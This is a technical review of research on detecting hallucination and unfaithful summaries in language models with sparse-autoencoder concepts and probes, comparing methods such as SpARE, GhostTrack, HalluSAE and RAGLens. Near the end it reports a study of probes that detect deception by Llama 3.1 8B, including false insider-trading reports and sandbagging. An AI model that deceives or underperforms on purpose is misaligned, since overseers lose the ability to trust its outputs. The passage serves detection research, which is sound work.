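The SAEs were trained on the base versions of Gemma 2, before Google trained them to chat, but the concepts also affect the chat versions. On 100 questions about unknown entities, strengthening the unknown-entity concept made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost every time. Removing that concept's direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. Strengthening the known-entity concept reduced refusals only slightly, and not at all in Llama 3.1 8B.

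A model that refuses less often can confabulate more. By default, the model declined to answer a question about the made-up player Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when the known-entity concept was strengthened. This is a single example, and the study measured how often the model refused, not how often it invented answers.

The edits were also very large, about twice the length of the residual-stream vector. The paper's examples for the player Leo Barnhorst show that pushing the model further towards "unknown" doesn't always make it more cautious. Without steering, Gemma 2 2B wrote that he was born in Berlin. At a strength of 200 it refused to answer, but at 500, within the range used for the main test, it called him a professional soccer player, although he comes from a dataset of basketball players.

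Ferrando and colleagues traced part of the effect to attention. In a closed-book answer, certain attention heads (parallel units within an attention block) copy facts from the last token of the name to the place where the answer begins. Strengthening the unknown-entity concept reduced attention to the name, and strengthening the known-entity concept increased it. The top unknown-entity concept lowered attention significantly more than nine of ten random concepts in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama, but more than only one of ten in Gemma 2 9B. The idea that this concept disrupts recall therefore has good support in two of the three models.

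### A concept for undisclosed information

In a separate experiment, Ferrando and colleagues looked for a concept that predicts wrong answers in Gemma 2B-IT, the model whose summaries Suresh and colleagues studied. They took activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and left out questions it refused to answer. The best concept, at layer 13, had an AUROC of 0.732 on new questions. Suresh and colleagues' probe, which used thousands of concepts, reached 0.708 on TriviaQA, though the two results come from different questions.

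The labels here measure knowledge, since the model had no source and an answer was either right or wrong. The concept would probably work poorly on summaries, judging by the ordinary text that activates it. Its strongest activations on web pages include a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation" and another that a patient's condition was not disclosed. Such phrases are common in news, and with max pooling a single one could give an article a high value for this concept even if the model summarised the article perfectly.

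### Facts that fine-tuning makes harder to reach

A model can also fail to state a fact it has stored. *MoRFI* (Dimakopoulos, Cohen and Konstas, 2026) studied a case in which further training causes this. The study sorted closed-book questions about entities by whether the original model could answer them. It then fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven equally large sets of questions and answers, with the share of unknown facts ranging from 0% to 100%. The Llama copy trained only on known facts answered 33.3% of the development questions correctly, compared with 17.8% for the copy trained only on unknown facts.

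MoRFI is a method for finding the concepts behind such a loss. It keeps concepts whose average activation rises or falls steadily as the share of unknown facts grows. To exclude accidental trends, it repeats the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of the questions and requires a concept to be among the 1,000 most changed in every resample. The researchers then steered the worst copy with each remaining concept, kept those that improved its accuracy, and tuned the strength of the edit.

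| Model | Trained on known facts | Trained on unknown facts | After steering with the best concept | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.3% | 17.8% | 23.8% | 39% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 36.0% | 19.1% | 22.7% | 21% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.9% | 15.7% | 21.9% | 38% |

The gains were almost as large on separate test questions, so they aren't just a result of tuning. Steering with concepts that showed no trend mostly lowered accuracy.

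The copy trained on known facts also got between 72% and 87% of the newly correct answers right. Dimakopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuning had blocked access to these facts without erasing them. However, the improvement was concentrated in geography. One of Llama's concepts normally responds to places, and more than half of the facts recovered through it concerned a country of origin. Questions about countries have few common answers, so steering a model towards country names might improve its guesses without restoring specific memories. The overlap between the two copies doesn't rule this out, because the better copy would also get the easy questions right. A breakdown by how common each answer is would help show whether steering restored memories or improved guesses.

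It is also unclear why weakening Llama's best concept worked better than strengthening it, since the concept had already become weaker as the share of unknown facts grew. As with RAGLens's concept for unsupported numbers, the trend in the concept's activation did not predict which way to change it.

MoRFI's labels measure the model's access to knowledge, because the model has no source and any answer that doesn't match the reference counts as a hallucination. The method also selects concepts by comparing several copies of a model. Such concepts may show that a copy has lost access to many facts without showing which of its answers are wrong.

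### Why knowledge can make a summary less faithful

Knowing an entity well removes one cause of error when a model answers closed-book, but it may add one when the model summarizes a document, because the model can replace the source's facts with its own stored version. If the entity is unfamiliar, the model has no stored version to substitute. Using paired documents, Zahraei and colleagues found that models are less faithful to claims they should disagree with.

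Familiarity can also help. Most news articles are accurate, so the model's stored knowledge usually agrees with the source and may help it avoid confusing names and roles. Familiarity could therefore help or hurt overall, depending on how often the articles contradict that knowledge.

A news article may name dozens of people and places, some famous and some obscure. After max pooling over the article, the known-entity and unknown-entity concepts will often both have high values, and the pooled values don't show which name the model is about to get wrong.

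### Choosing between the source and memory

A better candidate for predicting this kind of unfaithfulness is a concept that reflects whether the model will use the passage or its own memory. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) looked for such concepts in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, with a method they call SpARE. They used two question sets, NQSwap and Macnoise, whose passages contradict the answer the model remembers. NQSwap does this by swapping names in the passage.

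SpARE works in four steps:

1. The model answers questions with a contradictory passage in the prompt. The researchers separate the cases in which it followed the passage from those in which it answered from memory.
2. An SAE converts the residual stream at the prompt's last token into concept activations.
3. The researchers rank the concepts by mutual information with the model's choice and keep the top few. Concepts that are stronger on average before a passage-based answer become "source" concepts, and the others become "memory" concepts.
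4. On new questions, they weaken one group and strengthen the other at that same token, in several middle or later layers.

The size of each edit depends on what is already there. To steer towards memory, SpARE computes

amount removed from a source concept = min(z, s)

amount added to a memory concept = max(m − z, 0)

Here z is the concept's current activation, s is its average before passage-based answers, and m is its average before memory-based ones. If a source concept has an activation of 1.5 and s is 2, SpARE removes only 1.5, so the activation can't become negative. If a memory concept has an activation of 0.5 and m is 2, SpARE adds 1.5, but if the activation were already 2.5, it would add nothing. SpARE then multiplies the whole edit by a constant. The table shows the share of answers that exactly matched the remembered answer or the one in the passage.

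| Model and question set | Memory answers, before → after steering to memory | Source answers, before → after steering to source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, NQSwap | 26.6% → 47.5% | 42.7% → 77.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, NQSwap | 22.2% → 43.8% | 41.7% → 69.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, NQSwap | 26.3% → 44.1% | 46.0% → 73.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Macnoise | 19.0% → 30.7% | 69.4% → 92.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, Macnoise | 22.4% → 35.4% | 62.4% → 87.3% |
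| Gemma 2 9B, Macnoise | 17.1% → 35.5% | 59.3% → 88.0% |

The effect is large and occurs in both directions in all three models, so it is much stronger causal evidence than a drop in one group's average score. In Gemma 2 9B, SpARE changed fewer than 0.05% of the concepts in the edited layers. But on NQSwap, simply putting examples of the preferred answer in the prompt came close to SpARE. With this method, Llama 3 8B gave memory answers 43.7% of the time when the examples favored memory, and source answers 73.4% of the time when they favored the source.

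Both halves of the edit seem necessary. When Zhao and colleagues only removed the unwanted concepts, the model gave neither answer, and accuracy fell to zero. When they only added the wanted ones, results were worse than with no steering. The list of concepts may also be incomplete. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) gets better steering results by including concepts similar to the top-ranked ones than by keeping only the top-ranked ones.

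SpARE's labels measure faithfulness to a passage when the model has a memory that conflicts with it, so they involve both faithfulness and knowledge. They don't cover other causes of an unfaithful answer, such as mixing up two people in the passage.

Zhao and colleagues also trained dense probes to detect whether a passage contradicts the model's memory. The probes worked best in the middle layers. The conflict became easier to detect when the researchers steered the model towards the passage and harder to detect when they steered it towards memory. A warning based on these probes could therefore flag an answer that is faithful to the passage and miss one that isn't.

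All of this work concerns short answers, where the model makes one choice and researchers make an edit at one token. A summary involves many choices, and the model may follow the source in one sentence and its memory in the next. Zhao and colleagues say it is unclear whether their method works on longer texts.

### Competing concepts in GhostTrack

Other detectors look for signs of error without first identifying its source. *Ghost Tracks*, a paper listed by the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, proposes that a model hallucinates when it fails to select one of several competing possibilities. Its detector, GhostTrack, links SAE concepts from layer to layer. One concept tends to dominate in correct answers, while in hallucinated answers several are active for a while and none clearly dominates.

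The most informative signs are the entropy of the competing concepts and the margin by which the strongest one leads. Suppose three concepts account for 75%, 12.5% and 12.5% of the activation. Their entropy is 1.06 bits and the margin is 62.5 percentage points. If the shares are instead 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, the entropy rises to 1.56 bits and the margin falls to zero.

The AUROC on HaluEval's questions was 0.903 for Microsoft's small model Phi-2, but only 0.722 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.650 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The signal depends on the model or its SAE, so the Phi-2 result is a poor guide to how well the method would work with others. The paper describes the evidence as preliminary and correlational.

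HaluEval's labels measure factuality, meaning whether an answer is correct. *Spectral Geometry for Deep Learning* (2026) reports that the dataset derives from HotpotQA, whose questions come with Wikipedia passages. These passages normally support the correct answer, so a correct answer is usually also faithful. The labels therefore can't show whether the detector would recognise unfaithfulness separately from factual error.

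The two could differ when a source conflicts with the model's memory. If both dates of the Harwick bridge are strongly active inside the model and it uses the source's date, GhostTrack might flag the summary even though it is faithful. If the remembered date is much more active than the source's, one concept may dominate, and GhostTrack would then miss the unfaithful summary.

### Wrong and right tokens in HalluSAE

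Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, also treat hallucination as a process that develops across layers. For each token in Gemma 2 9B, they measure "potential energy", the squared distance between the token's concept activations and the average activations for correct answers. The difference in potential energy between wrong and correct answers was close to zero up to layer 22, then grew about twentyfold between layers 23 and 35.

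Within those layers, they rank each concept by how much it favours the wrong answer over the right one:

contribution = z × (effect on the wrong token − effect on the correct token)

Here z is the concept's activation, and each effect is how much one unit of activation directly raises the model's raw score for that token. A logistic regression on the top 100 concepts then predicts whether an answer is a hallucination. It had an AUC of 0.929 on HaluEval and 0.804 on TriviaQA, which it was not trained on.

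Some of the highest-ranked concepts appear with specific mistakes. One appeared when the model gave 1993 instead of the right year, and another when it confused Tesla with Edison or Newton with Einstein. These mistakes look like failures of recall. The concepts also seem tied to particular answers, so one that favours "Edison" would help whenever Edison is correct.

The reported figures need some caution because some are inconsistent. The paper gives the TriviaQA AUC as 0.804 in the main results and 0.840 in an appendix, and the training set size as 1,440 in one place and 1,260 in another.

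GPT-4o labelled the answers by comparing them with both a reference text and the correct answer, and human reviewers made the final decision. The labels therefore combine faithfulness and factuality, but only where the two agree. If the prompt left out the reference text, Gemma's errors reflect missing or inaccessible knowledge, even though GPT-4o used the text to identify them.

The Harwick bridge example shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of standard. The bridge opened in 1923, but the news item gives 1932. Suppose each year is one token, and a concept with an activation of 4 raises the score for 1923 by 0.5 per unit of activation and the score for 1932 by 0.1. For a closed-book question, 1932 is wrong, so the concept contributes 4 × (0.1 − 0.5) = −1.6 to error and counts as protective. For a summary of the news item, 1923 is the unfaithful answer, so the same effect on the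 scores contributes +1.6 and the concept counts as harmful.

### One bridge, two models

Suppose one model learned the bridge's true opening date from a history of the town, while another never read about the bridge. Each model first answers when the bridge opened, without a source, and then summarises the news item with the misprint.

| Task | Model | Likely date | What known- and unknown-entity concepts predict | What source and memory concepts predict |
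|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book question | Knows the bridge | 1923, correct | A correct answer | Nothing, because there is no source |
| Closed-book question | Doesn't know it | An invented year, or a refusal | An error or a refusal | Nothing, because there is no source |
| Summary | Knows the bridge | 1932 if it follows the item, 1923 if it follows memory | No problem, which is wrong if memory wins | Which of the two dates it will write |
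| Summary | Doesn't know it | 1932, faithful | An error, which is probably a false alarm | Little, because no stored date competes |

The entity concepts give useful predictions for the closed-book question, but they could rank the two models in the wrong order for the summary, because the model that knows the bridge is more likely to replace the date. The model that doesn't know the bridge can still make a mistake, for example by copying 1932 as 1923. Its summary would then be identical to one written from memory, but a memory concept should be only weakly active.

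If the newspaper had printed the right date, the source and memory concepts would be much less useful. A strong memory concept might still mean that the model was ignoring the item, but the summary would give the date as 1923 either way and count as faithful. On a collection of accurate articles, even a perfect indicator of reliance on memory might predict few of the unfaithful summaries, because most would have other causes, such as the model misreading the article or making up details.

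Researchers could test these predictions by combining the two kinds of experiment. They would use closed-book questions to establish which entities a model knows, then have it summarise matched articles about known and unknown entities, some with true facts and some with altered facts. If the known-entity concept predicted correct closed-book answers but more unfaithful summaries of the altered articles, that would directly confirm that a signal of knowledge can also be a signal of unfaithfulness.

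## Tests against simpler probes and new data

A detector can do well on a benchmark just by recognising the kinds of text that often contain errors. Dubanowska and colleagues found that this explains most of the success of several detectors on RAGTruth, the human-labelled dataset that Xiong and colleagues later used for RAGLens. They examined five detectors that use a model's internal activations:

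- ReDeEP, which measures attention to the source and reliance on stored knowledge
- SAPLMA, a classifier that looks for signs of truth or falsehood in a model's hidden states
- a logistic regression on the residual stream at the last token, which is a simple dense probe
- a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same kind of activations
- a probe on SAE concept activations

### The task-type shortcut

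RAGTruth's summarisation and question-answering tasks use ordinary prose as the source, while its data-to-text task uses information about a business in JSON. Across the dataset, 86% of Llama 2 7B's data-to-text answers are unfaithful, compared with 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A detector can therefore be right most of the time by recognising JSON, without checking the answer. The format is easy to detect from the activations, since a logistic regression on the model's last layer identified the data-to-text prompts with an AUC of 1.0.

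To measure the effect, Dubanowska and colleagues built a naive classifier that gives every data-to-text answer a score of 1 (unfaithful) and every other answer a score of 0. The error rates in the test set imply these counts for Llama 2 7B:

| Task | Unfaithful | Faithful | Naive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text | 123 | 27 | 1 |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 | 0 |
| Summarisation | 51 | 99 | 0 |
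| Total | 226 | 224 | |

The AUC counts a tie between an unfaithful and a faithful answer as half. Data-to-text accounts for 123 of the 226 unfaithful answers (54.4%) but only 27 of the 224 faithful ones (12.1%).

chance of a correct ranking = 0.544 × 0.879 = 0.479

chance of a tie = 0.544 × 0.121 + 0.456 × 0.879 = 0.466

AUC = 0.479 + 0.466 / 2 = 0.712

The naive classifier gives all answers within a task the same score, so its AUC within any one task is exactly 0.5. Yet its overall AUC is close to the published figures for real detectors on the same answers. SAPLMA had 0.704, the better of two versions of ReDeEP had 0.746, and SEP, a probe that estimates semantic entropy from hidden states, had 0.714. With Llama 2 13B, the naive classifier reached 0.809 and ReDeEP 0.824.

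A detector could also reach 0.75 by checking answers, so these similar scores don't prove that the detectors rely on the task type. Dubanowska and colleagues therefore scored each task separately, which removes any benefit from recognising the task. The table gives the AUCs for Llama 2 7B.

| Detector | Question answering | Data-to-text | Summarisation | All tasks together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
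| ReDeEP | 0.636 | 0.395 | 0.577 | 0.732 |
| SAPLMA | 0.570 | 0.548 | 0.596 | 0.749 |
| Logistic regression | 0.690 | 0.656 | 0.638 | 0.795 |
| Random forest | 0.682 | 0.523 | 0.641 | 0.699 |
| SAE probe | 0.711 | 0.639 | 0.618 | 0.711 |

Most of the scores fall sharply. ReDeEP does worse than guessing on data-to-text, but this could be chance because the test contains only 27 faithful answers for that task. The methods retain a modest ability to detect unfaithful answers, and the simple probes are at least as good at this as ReDeEP and SAPLMA.

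The SAE probe did best on question answering, but logistic regression did better on the other two tasks and overall. Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that SAE concepts give no consistent benefit. With 150 answers per task, these scores have a standard error of roughly 0.04, so the differences between the two probes on each task are too small to show that either is better.

The AUCs reported for the SAE probe also appear to be balanced accuracies. On question answering, the reported precision and recall imply that the probe caught 41 of the 52 unfaithful answers and wrongly flagged 36 of the 98 faithful ones. Those counts give a balanced accuracy of 71.1%, the same figure that the table lists as the AUC. The two measures are equal when the AUC is computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of the probe's continuous scores. The logistic regression and random forest results show the same pattern,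 but those for ReDeEP and SAPLMA don't. The table therefore probably understates how well the three simpler probes rank answers compared with ReDeEP and SAPLMA.

### From RAGTruth to other data

Dubanowska and colleagues next tested the detectors on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. Llama 2 7B answered the questions, and Llama 3 70B graded each answer against a reference answer.

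| Detector | Trained or tuned on SQuAD | Trained or tuned on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.516 | 0.516 |
| Logistic regression | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.658 | 0.503 |
| SAE probe | 0.668 | 0.485 |

The three probes can learn something useful from SQuAD itself, but training on RAGTruth doesn't help them on SQuAD. SAPLMA also scored only 0.552 on SQuAD after training on RAGTruth. Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth worked no better. Logistic regression scored 0.448 and the SAE probe scored 0.500. ReDeEP doesn't train on labels, but it has settings that researchers tune for each dataset. Its AUC for Llama 3 8B on Dolly was 0.622 with settings tuned on Dolly and 0.501 with settings tuned on RAGTruth.

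Part of the loss may come from differences in how the datasets were labeled. Human annotators marked unsupported words in RAGTruth, whereas a model judged whether each SQuAD answer matched the reference. A probe could therefore transfer well to SQuAD's passages and still make predictions that don't match the model's labels.

The SAE probe's tests between RAGTruth tasks show that its threshold did not transfer, but not whether its ranking of answers did. After training on one task, the probe scored between 0.500 and 0.505 on each of the others because it labelled every answer, or all but one, as unfaithful. A probe can do this and still rank answers perfectly. If it gave all faithful summaries a score of 0.6 and all unfaithful ones 0.8, with a threshold of 0.5, it would flag everything and have a balanced accuracy of 50%, but its true AUC would be 1.

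The researchers apparently did use continuous scores for SAPLMA, and its AUCs ranged from 0.458 to 0.653 across tasks, so it does transfer poorly. But the paper's claim that generalisation to new data is "currently out of reach" is too broad now that RAGLens has transferred well between some datasets and tasks, though it failed on others. RAGLens pools concepts over the answer alone, while the SAE probe used either the answer's last token or the highest activation over the prompt and answer together. These differences may matter. In the combined version, for example, concepts from a long source could hide a brief error in the answer.

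Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every new detector with a naive classifier and a linear probe, and testing it on a dataset not used to train or tune it. They also suggest looking for signals of narrower kinds of error, such as failure to recognise an entity, instead of one signal for all hallucinations.

### SAE probes on 113 tasks

RAGTruth and SQuAD are only two datasets, and unfaithfulness is hard to define. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared SAE probes with dense probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, most with clearer labels. The tasks included deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether an athlete plays basketball, and whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main tests used Gemma 2 9B.

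For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues compared two toolkits. The first contained five methods that used the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network. The second contained the same five methods plus SAE probes, which were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 concepts whose average activation at the last token differed most between the two classes. In each toolkit, they picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and measured its AUC on separate test data. This prevents SAE probes from looking good merely because the researchers tried many of them and reported one that scored well by chance.

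With up to 1,024 training examples per task, the second toolkit selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and its average test AUC was slightly lower than the first's. On average, SAE probes gave no meaningful improvement when Kantamneni and colleagues trained on as few as two examples, made one class up to 19 times as common as the other, or flipped up to half of the labels at random. They ran these tests because a few meaningful concepts should be harder to overfit than thousands of raw numbers, which might make SAE probes more useful when labels are scarce. In 2025, Google DeepMind also reported negative results for SAEs on practical tasks.

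Logistic regression also generalised better than SAE probes to altered data. In one of eight such tests, the probes had to detect the phrase "living room" in English texts and then its translation in French ones. One concept had an AUC of 0.99 on the English texts but 0.64 on the French ones, because it was active on the English phrase and not at all on its translation. The concept responds to the English words specifically, which its natural label, "living room", would not make clear. Similarly, a concept for unsupported dates might respond only to the phrases that introduce dates in the training data.

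### Pooling and the choice of dense probe

The Gemma 2B probe and RAGLens both use max pooling, so Kantamneni and colleagues' tests with pooled activations are especially relevant. SAE probes that used only the last token beat the dense probes on 2.2% of datasets. With max pooling, this rose to 19.6%, but the dense probes still used only the last token. Pooling raw activations in the same way works badly, because a single number in the residual stream usually has no meaning of its own. The researchers therefore gave the dense probe a learned form of pooling:

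a_t = exp(x_t · q) / Σ exp(x_s · q)

score = Σ a_t (x_t · v)

Here x_t is the residual-stream vector of token t. The learned vector q determines each token's weight, and the learned vector v determines what the probe measures at that token. If x_t · q is 0, 2 and 0 for three tokens, their weights are about 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, so the score mostly reflects the second token. When both kinds of probe could use either the last token or pooling, the SAE probes did better on only 8.7% of datasets.

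The three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper says that the pooling test used 60. Either way, a few datasets account for the changes. Still, the result shows how much an SAE's apparent advantage can depend on a weak baseline. Xiong and colleagues compared RAGLens's concepts with individual values in the residual stream, which are a weak dense baseline. A fair dense comparison for RAGLens or the Gemma 2B probe would use learned pooling.

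SAE concepts had one clear success, on a set of sentences that people had labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models relabel 1,000 of them, and their majority vote differed from 25% of the original labels. On those sentences, a single concept for ungrammatical text matched the new labels more often than a probe with 128 concepts, which did much better than logistic regression. All three had about the same accuracy on the whole set. A single concept has little capacity to learn systematic labelling mistakes, which could be useful for confabulation because HHEM's scores and RAGTruth's annotations both miss many errors. However, a researcher would first have to find a concept for unfaithfulness as clear as the one for bad grammar.

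### New combinations of concepts

An SAE probe should in principle have an advantage when familiar concepts appear in new combinations. Suppose all the invented numbers in a training set are in restaurant reviews. A dense probe might learn to flag restaurants, while a probe with a separate concept for invented numbers could also find them in news articles. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues tested this idea in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), using artificial data whose true concepts they knew.

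They generated lists of concept activations z and compressed them into shorter vectors y = Wz, so that several concepts had to share each dimension, as researchers believe happens in language models. In a small version with three concepts, the training data contained concepts 1 and 2 together, and concepts 2 and 3 together. The test data contained concepts 1 and 3 together, and the probe had to tell whether concept 1's activation was above 0.5.

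The researchers compared SAEs with an older method called sparse coding. Instead of computing all concept activations in one step, as an SAE's encoder does, this method searches separately for the best short list of concepts for each input:

minimise ½‖y − Wh‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Given the true concept directions, sparse coding was about 97% accurate on new combinations. When it had to learn the directions from data with up to 500 concepts, its accuracy reached 92%, compared with 83% for a linear probe. SAEs did not consistently outperform the linear probe at any size. Their main fault was learning the wrong directions, and running sparse coding on those directions did not fix the problem. With thousands of concepts, sparse coding also failed to learn good directions.

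This gives some support to the idea behind SAE probes, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for it. If 100 of a million possible concepts are active at once, a non-linear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear method needs about 20,000. The residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 dimensions. A better method of learning concepts might therefore detect things that a linear probe can't, but current SAEs don't seem to do this.

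The differences were much smaller on real text. Across eight classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% for sparse coding, 95.6% for a linear probe on raw activations and 94.6% for an SAE. These tests used new examples of the same kind as the training data, since no public benchmark holds back known combinations of concepts in ordinary text. The results on artificial data suggest a reason for poor transfer, but nobody has confirmed that this reason applies to confabulation.

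### Concepts that change with the random seed

Researchers who claim to have found a "confabulation concept" in one SAE should check whether it also appears in a second. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting weights. They counted two concepts as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of the concepts in one SAE reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

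The unstable concepts tended to respond to superficial features of the text. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of unstable concepts and 11.3% of stable ones, but mentioned phrases for only 4.1% of unstable concepts and 32.0% of stable ones. GPT-5 guessed whether a concept was stable from its description alone with 88% accuracy. A concept for unsupported numbers sounds stable from its description, but the only way to check is to retrain the SAE.

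Concept stability depends heavily on the type of SAE. The figures above are for SAEs that keep a fixed number of concepts active at each token, like RAGLens's SAE for Llama 2 7B. In SAEs that used an L1 penalty instead, under 1% of concepts were unstable and 76–81% were stable, but these SAEs reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training improved stability only up to a point, and about 8% of concepts remained unstable after 10 billion tokens.

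Heap, Lawson and colleagues found that automatic descriptions can score highly even for a model with random weights. Stability is a better check, since hardly any concepts were stable when Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a random version of GPT-2. Descriptions can also be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a concept that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, although its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

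However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable concepts of different SAEs together span much the same part of the activation space, even though the individual directions differ, so these concepts are not just noise. In the same way, arrows pointing north and east can describe every point on a flat surface, but so can arrows pointing north-east and south-east, and neither pair is more real than the other.

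Because of these shared subspaces, the seed objection doesn't undermine methods that use many concepts at once, such as the Gemma 2B probe and the typo experiments by Suresh and colleagues. Those experiments also used only SAEs with an L1 penalty, the most stable kind in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison. But a stable subspace can contain many equally good sets of directions, so the objection still applies to claims about a single named concept.

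### Massive activations

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that choosing the most important concepts by switching each one off and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen can select the least reproducible ones. Many language models produce a few extremely large values in the residual stream, often at the first token of a text. These massive activations lie mostly along one direction. In the middle layers of the ten models tested, that direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variation in activations.

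An SAE can rebuild such a large value in many ways. Suppose the vector is (12, 0, 0). A single concept with direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 12 reproduces it exactly. So do two concepts with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0) and activations of 10 each, because their second coordinates cancel. An SAE trained with another seed might use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. If a researcher switches off one concept of the first pair, the vector becomes (6, −8, 0) or (6, 8, 0), and the model receives a large value in a coordinate that was originally zero. Removing the concept upsets this balance, so the concept looks extremely important whether or not it represents anything in the text.

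In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important concepts had no match in another SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen concepts. An L1 penalty largely prevents the problem because it penalizes total activation, which is 12 for the single concept in the example and 20 for the pair. Gemma 2 models were also mostly unaffected, with 87% of the top 50 concepts shared in the 2B version and 92% in the 9B version.

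For models with the problem, Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back afterwards. The share of top concepts that reappeared rose to between 73% and 99.5%. Leaving the affected concepts out of an existing SAE's ranking worked almost as well. Neither change should make much difference to a probe. In four text-classification tasks, removing the direction changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

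The Gemma 2B probe and RAGLens rank concepts by how well they predict a label, so massive activations are a minor problem for their predictions. RAGLens also pools only over the answer's tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, leaving out the first token reduces the dominant direction's share of the variation from 97% to 3%.

Interventions are more vulnerable because switching off a concept in such a balanced group would disturb the model for reasons unrelated to confabulation. One of the ten concepts that Suresh and colleagues suppressed in Gemma 2B could belong to such a group. This may be unlikely, given the results for Gemma 2, but Delisle and Tan did not test the original Gemma. Researchers could check by finding the dominant direction at layer 11 and comparing it with the ten concepts' directions.

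### Readable reasons for an alarm

An SAE probe's mistakes can be easier to find than those of an equally accurate dense probe. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT text. A single concept had an AUC of 0.82, but it was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers then found that the AI texts in the dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. Someone who examined RAGLens's concepts in the same way might notice one for JSON field names and discard it. In the punctuation example, though, the researchers also made the discovery using logistic regression, by running it on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most strongly.

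Readable directions may also help a probe transfer to new data. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes to detect deception by Llama 3.1 8B in role-playing scenarios, then tested them on other kinds of deception. They used principal components (the directions along which the activations vary most) instead of SAE concepts. A language model described 100 of these directions from examples in the role-playing data, and a judge model rated how likely each was to generalise. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 with the highest rating.

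Restricting the probe to those 19 directions raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 for false reports about insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.662 for sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly. The 19 directions with the most variation did much worse in both tests. The study covers only one model and one training dataset, but researchers could try a similar experiment for confabulation: remove RAGLens's concepts for restaurants, sports and other subjects, keep those for unsupported details, and test whether the detector transfers better. When Kantamneni and colleagues selected SAE concepts in a similar way, AUC on altered data improved by only 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another.

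### RAGLens and the remaining shortcuts

The objection about JSON prompts does not apply to RAGLens's AUCs within single tasks, but those tests seem to mix answers by several models, so recognising which model wrote an answer could still raise the scores. Dubanowska and colleagues list error rates for each of RAGTruth's six models, which show how large this effect could be.

About 6% of GPT-3.5's summaries are unfaithful, compared with 65% of Mistral 7B's. A detector that only identified which model wrote each answer, and ranked the answer by that model's error rate, would have an AUC of about 0.78 on summaries, 0.73 on question answering and 0.85 on data-to-text. RAGLens's AUCs on the same tasks are 0.819, 0.884 and 0.845.

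RAGLens clearly does better than this on question answering, but it has only a small lead on summaries and none on data-to-text. High scores within a task are therefore weaker evidence than they appear, although the calculation doesn't show that RAGLens recognises the writer, since it assumes perfect recognition and an even mix of all six models. Xiong and colleagues' three tests with edited sources avoid this problem, because the answer and its writer stay the same.

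The SAE probe in Dubanowska and colleagues' study avoids both shortcuts because it was scored on one model's answers to one task at a time. Its balanced accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 71.1%. RAGLens might do better under the same conditions because it selects concepts differently, allows each concept to have a nonlinear effect, and excludes the prompt when pooling activations.
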